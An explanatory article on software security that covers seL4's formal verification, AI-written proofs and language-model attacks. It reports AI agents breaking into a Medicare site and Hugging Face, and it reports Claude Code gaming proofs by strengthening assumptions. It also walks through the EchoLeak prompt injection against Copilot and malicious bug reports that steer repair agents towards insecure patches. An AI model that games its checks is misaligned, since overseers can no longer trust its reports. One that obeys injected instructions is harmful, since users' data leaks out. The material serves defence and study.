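An Australian gym's booking system had a missing permission check, much like the clinic website whose patients could read each other's results. Basic practice would probably have prevented this flaw, but that was the responsibility of the software's developer. Developers routinely check that users can see only what they are entitled to see. A gym that buys its booking system can list every computer it has and install every patch on the first day, and still be exposed until the developer notices the mistake.

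The Medicare statistics website that an OpenAI agent entered was old. The basics would probably have worked here too, starting with Murray's first step. An up-to-date list of systems that noted which ones outsiders could reach should have prompted someone to update, isolate or shut down the site. There was a reason for the site to be online if it published statistics, but much less reason for it to give access to non-public files.

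The agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, through a previously unknown flaw that had no patch, so faster patching could not have kept it out. Limiting what each system can reach and watching for unusual activity might have contained the damage, which is why the Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to assume that breaches will occur.

Other evidence from 2026 supports focusing on basic security measures. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and Martin writes that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. GAO describes a widespread attack in February in which someone with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen credentials to get into devices with weak passwords and no second login check. Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's Cyber Division expects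 the measures that would have stopped past attacks to prevent those of the next 18 months, according to OODA Loop's *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*.

These cases may somewhat overstate how much basic security measures help. An agent that finds a working password has no reason to look for an unknown flaw, so its use of the password is little evidence of whether it could have found and exploited such a flaw. As organisations close the easy routes, more attacks may resemble the one on Hugging Face. An organisation's protection against those attacks depends on how many flaws its suppliers left in the software.

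## Building software that is secure from the start

In his June 2026 article, Murray argues that because AI has made vulnerabilities easy to find, the next generation of software must be secure by construction, meaning designed and built so that whole classes of vulnerability cannot occur. He calls this the work of his research career. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies also want secure design to become standard practice.

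A patch can add the missing permission check to the clinic website, but the developer may forget the check again on the next page. If the developer instead writes one function that returns only the logged-in patient's records, and gives the pages no other way to reach the database, a forgotten check on a page can't expose another patient's results. The whole site then depends on that function, so it is worth a lot of effort to get right.

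### What Murray's team proved about seL4

The most thorough way to get such a piece of code right is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification. Murray did much of his verification work on seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the computer's memory and decides which program runs when, so a flaw in it can expose everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only the few jobs that need this much power, and it has 8,830 lines of C code.

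By 2011, researchers had proved that the seL4 kernel's code does only what its specification allows, and that a program running on the kernel can change only what it has permission to change. In their 2013 paper *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues added a proof that the kernel keeps information confidential.

They proved a form of noninterference. A program has this property if any two runs that differ only in their secret inputs give the same public outputs. In the following program, `secret` is either 0 or 1, and anyone can read `public` at the end:

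```
public = 0
if secret == 1: public = 1
```

`public` ends as 0 if the secret is 0 and as 1 if the secret is 1. The program fails because changing only the secret changed the public output. Neither line copies the secret into `public`, so a search for direct copying would miss the leak. A program that did this for each bit of a 128-bit encryption key would reveal the whole key.

seL4 can divide a computer into partitions, with a policy that lists which partitions may send information to which. Imagine a computer with secret files in one partition and a web browser in another, where the policy allows nothing to pass from the files to the browser. Run the computer twice, changing only the secret files. According to the proof, the browser's partition has the same contents in both runs after any number of steps. This holds even if every program outside the kernel is malicious, the programs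 work together, and the attacker knows all the code.

The proof also revealed channels that surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object once no references to it remain, so a program that gave up its own reference could find out whether another partition still had one. The team closed this channel by requiring a spare reference that no partition can delete.

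A partition can hold a whole copy of Linux, so developers can keep using ordinary software and rely on the small verified kernel to confine it. Hackers may still break into that copy of Linux and steal whatever is in its partition, but the kernel should stop them from reading other partitions.

### The fine print

The 2013 proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code all work correctly. It also requires operators to switch off device interrupts, the signals that a network card, for example, sends when data arrives. Software then has to check each device repeatedly.

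The proof does not cover timing either. Suppose the second line of the example program were `if secret == 1: wait one second`. `public` would be 0 in both runs, so the program would pass unless time counted as an output, but anyone who timed it could learn the secret. Researchers are still working on this gap. According to Trustworthy Systems (2026), a research group that presented at a summit in September 2026, Robert Sison, who shared the Eureka Prize with Murray, spoke there about verifying seL4's protection against timing leaks.

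In *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) compare such assumptions to the small print of an insurance policy. They found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's website explains that the proofs do not guarantee this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to teach it.

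One of their examples comes from Murray's own proof. His team had warned that a leak could exist in a part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found one on the same type of processor the team had used. The kernel didn't clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one program could conceivably have used it to signal to another. The proof was still logically valid, but the team's model of the processor had left that piece out.

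Another example is Murray's prize-winning desktop device. Developers of a system like this may need to keep memory separate but not need to prevent leaks through interrupts. But the 2013 theorem assumes that device interrupts are off, so it doesn't guarantee even memory separation in a system that leaves them on. Murray and van Oorschot thought a suitable version of the theorem might exist, but nobody had proved it.

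Trying to prove a system secure can also lead to changes that stop no attack. Two cryptographers added an extra message to WireGuard, a protocol for private internet connections, so that they could analyse the protocol with standard techniques. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the original was insecure or just harder to prove secure. Murray and van Oorschot also expected a proof to keep some value after one of its assumptions fails, but they knew of no way to measure how much.

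Murray has since tested this on another of his own projects. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) verified a program that checks whether a small change to a picture could change how a neural network classifies it. Suppose a network scores a handwritten digit 6 points higher as a 3 than as anything else, and this lead can shrink by at most 10 points per unit of change. A change of 0.3 units can then reduce the lead by at most 3 points, so the program certifies the answer.

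That guarantee assumes that the network calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round them. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates caused by rounding. On normally trained networks, he found none for ordinary test pictures at the usual size of change. A security proof matters most under attack, however, and an attacker who controls the network's internal numbers can make the rounding errors far larger. In that case, he found false certificates for 24 of 9,549 certified digits and for 7.9% of the certified pictures in a harder set.

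Murray then developed a method that allows for rounding and had a computer check the proofs. This result is also limited, because he ran his experiments with a separate program that he has not verified.

### Whether AI makes proofs affordable

The main argument against verifying more software has been the amount of work it takes. The 2013 proof took Murray and colleagues about 51 person-months, on top of 10 person-months for the proof about permissions and around 25 person-years for the proof that the code meets its specification. Together, the three proofs took about 30 person-years for 8,830 lines of code, or roughly 300 lines per person-year. At the same rate, ten million lines would take more than 30,000 person-years.

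AI could lower this cost a lot, because machines can easily check proofs. If an AI agent writes a faulty proof, the checker rejects it and the agent can try again. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026), by researchers at Berkeley, Google and Santa Cruz, describes a system that writes a program and its proof together. The system succeeded on all seven specifications in a test involving databases spread over several computers, at an average of 6.8 hours and $106 each, while leading coding agents succeeded on only two.

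*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that Claude Code was better at writing proofs than systems built for the purpose. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security software, and the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. The same reduction would bring seL4's 30 person-years down to between nine and eighteen person-months, though the comparison is rough because the projects used different languages and methods. Ten million lines of code would still take many hundreds of person-years, so a small verified core that confines other software remains the more realistic plan for now.

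The savings may be smaller for a project that starts with no proofs. *SeVerus* (2026) took verified projects and removed increasing amounts of their proof material, then asked agents to fill in what was missing. The agents succeeded less often and cost more as more was removed.

Agents can also make a proof easier by changing what it proves. In *Assuming You Knew* (2026), a researcher who used Claude Code for proofs about information flow found it prone to "cheating by strengthening assumptions". For example, a proof checker would accept a theorem that a program keeps its secrets as long as nobody attacks it, because the theorem is true, so a person has to read it and notice that it is useless. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, the developers likewise needed tests and human review of the specifications to catch some defects that the prover could not detect.

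AI is therefore reducing the work of writing proofs faster than the work of checking whether they prove the right thing, which was Murray and van Oorschot's concern. Murray's own use of AI reflects this. He used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout his 2026 research on rounding, including to develop the ideas and proofs, but he guided each step and audited the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems.

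Murray's March 2026 article in The Conversation probably describes this project, since the tools and steps match, but he does not name the paper. The article warns against letting AI take over a student's apprenticeship, and verification is a good example of the risk. Murray can audit a theorem written by AI because he spent years proving theorems himself, so a student who leaves that work to an agent may never learn to spot useless theorems.

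### Why language models are harder to secure

None of the five Conversation articles by Murray found up to December 2026 is about prompt injection, data leakage or AI-generated code. The arguments on these subjects come from other people.

Murray's work on image classifiers does not transfer easily to language models. Researchers have recently applied similar checks to models with billions of parameters, so size alone is not the obstacle. But those checks cover small changes to an input, and an attacker can write any email they like. A proof also needs a precise specification, which is very hard to write for "a helpful answer" or "a harmful request".

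Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in what it reads, can leak private data. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, describes an attack called EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read its user's email. The attacker sent an email that instructed Copilot to include an image in its answer and put the user's private data in the image's web address. When the user's software fetched the image, it sent the data out as part of the address.

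This resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Suppose the clinic's receptionist types a patient's name into a search box, and the website pastes the name into a command in the database language SQL. An attacker could type a quotation mark, which ends the name, followed by an instruction to list every patient. The standard fix, which makes the query secure by construction, is to send the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database treats whatever someone types as a name.

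In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post, Britain's NCSC explains why the same fix does not work for language models. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can label part of the text as data, but nothing inside the model enforces the label. The agency warns that there may never be a complete fix and advises developers to limit the harm a successful injection can do.

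### Limiting the damage from outside the model

One way to limit the harm is to fix an agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. Dongol analyses agents that work this way and also have a separate monitor to allow or deny each action. The analysis compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys instructions hidden in what it reads. The real agent passes the integrity test if an attacker can make it do only what the imaginary agent could also do.

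Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The imaginary agent makes one payment, to whoever the invoice names. If a hidden instruction makes the real agent also pay a criminal called Mallory, it fails the test, because no invoice could make the imaginary agent pay twice. It also fails if it deletes Bob's email. But if the instruction only changes the payee from Bob to Mallory, the agent passes, because Mallory could have done the same by putting her name on the invoice. The user would still lose the money. To prevent this, the plan would have to include a check of the payee, such as comparing the account number with the one Bob used last time.

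EchoLeak also passes the integrity test, since Copilot puts images in its answers anyway, but it fails a separate confidentiality test, which compares what the two agents reveal.

These proofs hold even if the model misbehaves, because they assume that the attacker chooses which hidden instructions it follows, much as the seL4 proof assumes that every program outside the kernel is malicious. Dongol had the proofs checked in Isabelle, the same software that Murray's team used for seL4. The proofs apply to simplified descriptions of agents and attacks, so the makers of a commercial assistant would still have to show that their product fits those descriptions.

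The approach also makes agents less useful. An agent with a fixed plan can pay an invoice, but it cannot safely act on a request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", because the plan would then depend on the email. The approach offers less protection when the model itself makes the security decision. In one of Dongol's examples, a support desk relies on a model to check customers' credentials, and an injected instruction makes the model accept anyone. Ordinary code that compares the credential with a stored one would not have this weakness.

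### Code that AI writes

AI also writes a growing share of software. In July 2025, the security company Veracode reported that code from more than 100 language models contained a known type of flaw in 45% of its tests. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws and chose tasks where they were likely, so the rate for everyday code may be lower. The models it tested are also now old.

Attackers can add to these flaws on purpose. In 2025, Murray used the social network Bluesky to recommend *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025), a paper on AI tools that read bug reports and write patches. Many open-source projects accept bug reports from anyone, so an attacker can submit one that describes a believable problem and steers the tool towards an insecure fix. The researchers built a prototype that writes such reports automatically. They also tested defences, including AI filters that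 screen the reports and tools that inspect the patches, and found important limitations.

Separating instructions from data would not solve this problem, because the tool is supposed to follow the instructions in the bug report. Checking that the patch works does not help much either. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that malicious reports steered several models towards vulnerable code while the tools still fixed about as many bugs as before. GPT-5-Mini fixed more bugs with malicious reports (at least 62%) than with benign ones (55.3%), perhaps because the malicious reports gave it more explicit instructions.

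The attacks worked best when the flaw fitted naturally into the repair. For example, it was easier to get a tool to use a weak hash, an outdated way of scrambling data such as passwords, than to write code that lets users reach files outside their own folder. Formal verification would help against patches like these only if the specification covered the flaw. A proof that a login page accepts the right password and rejects wrong ones would still succeed with a weak hash unless the specification also required a strong one.
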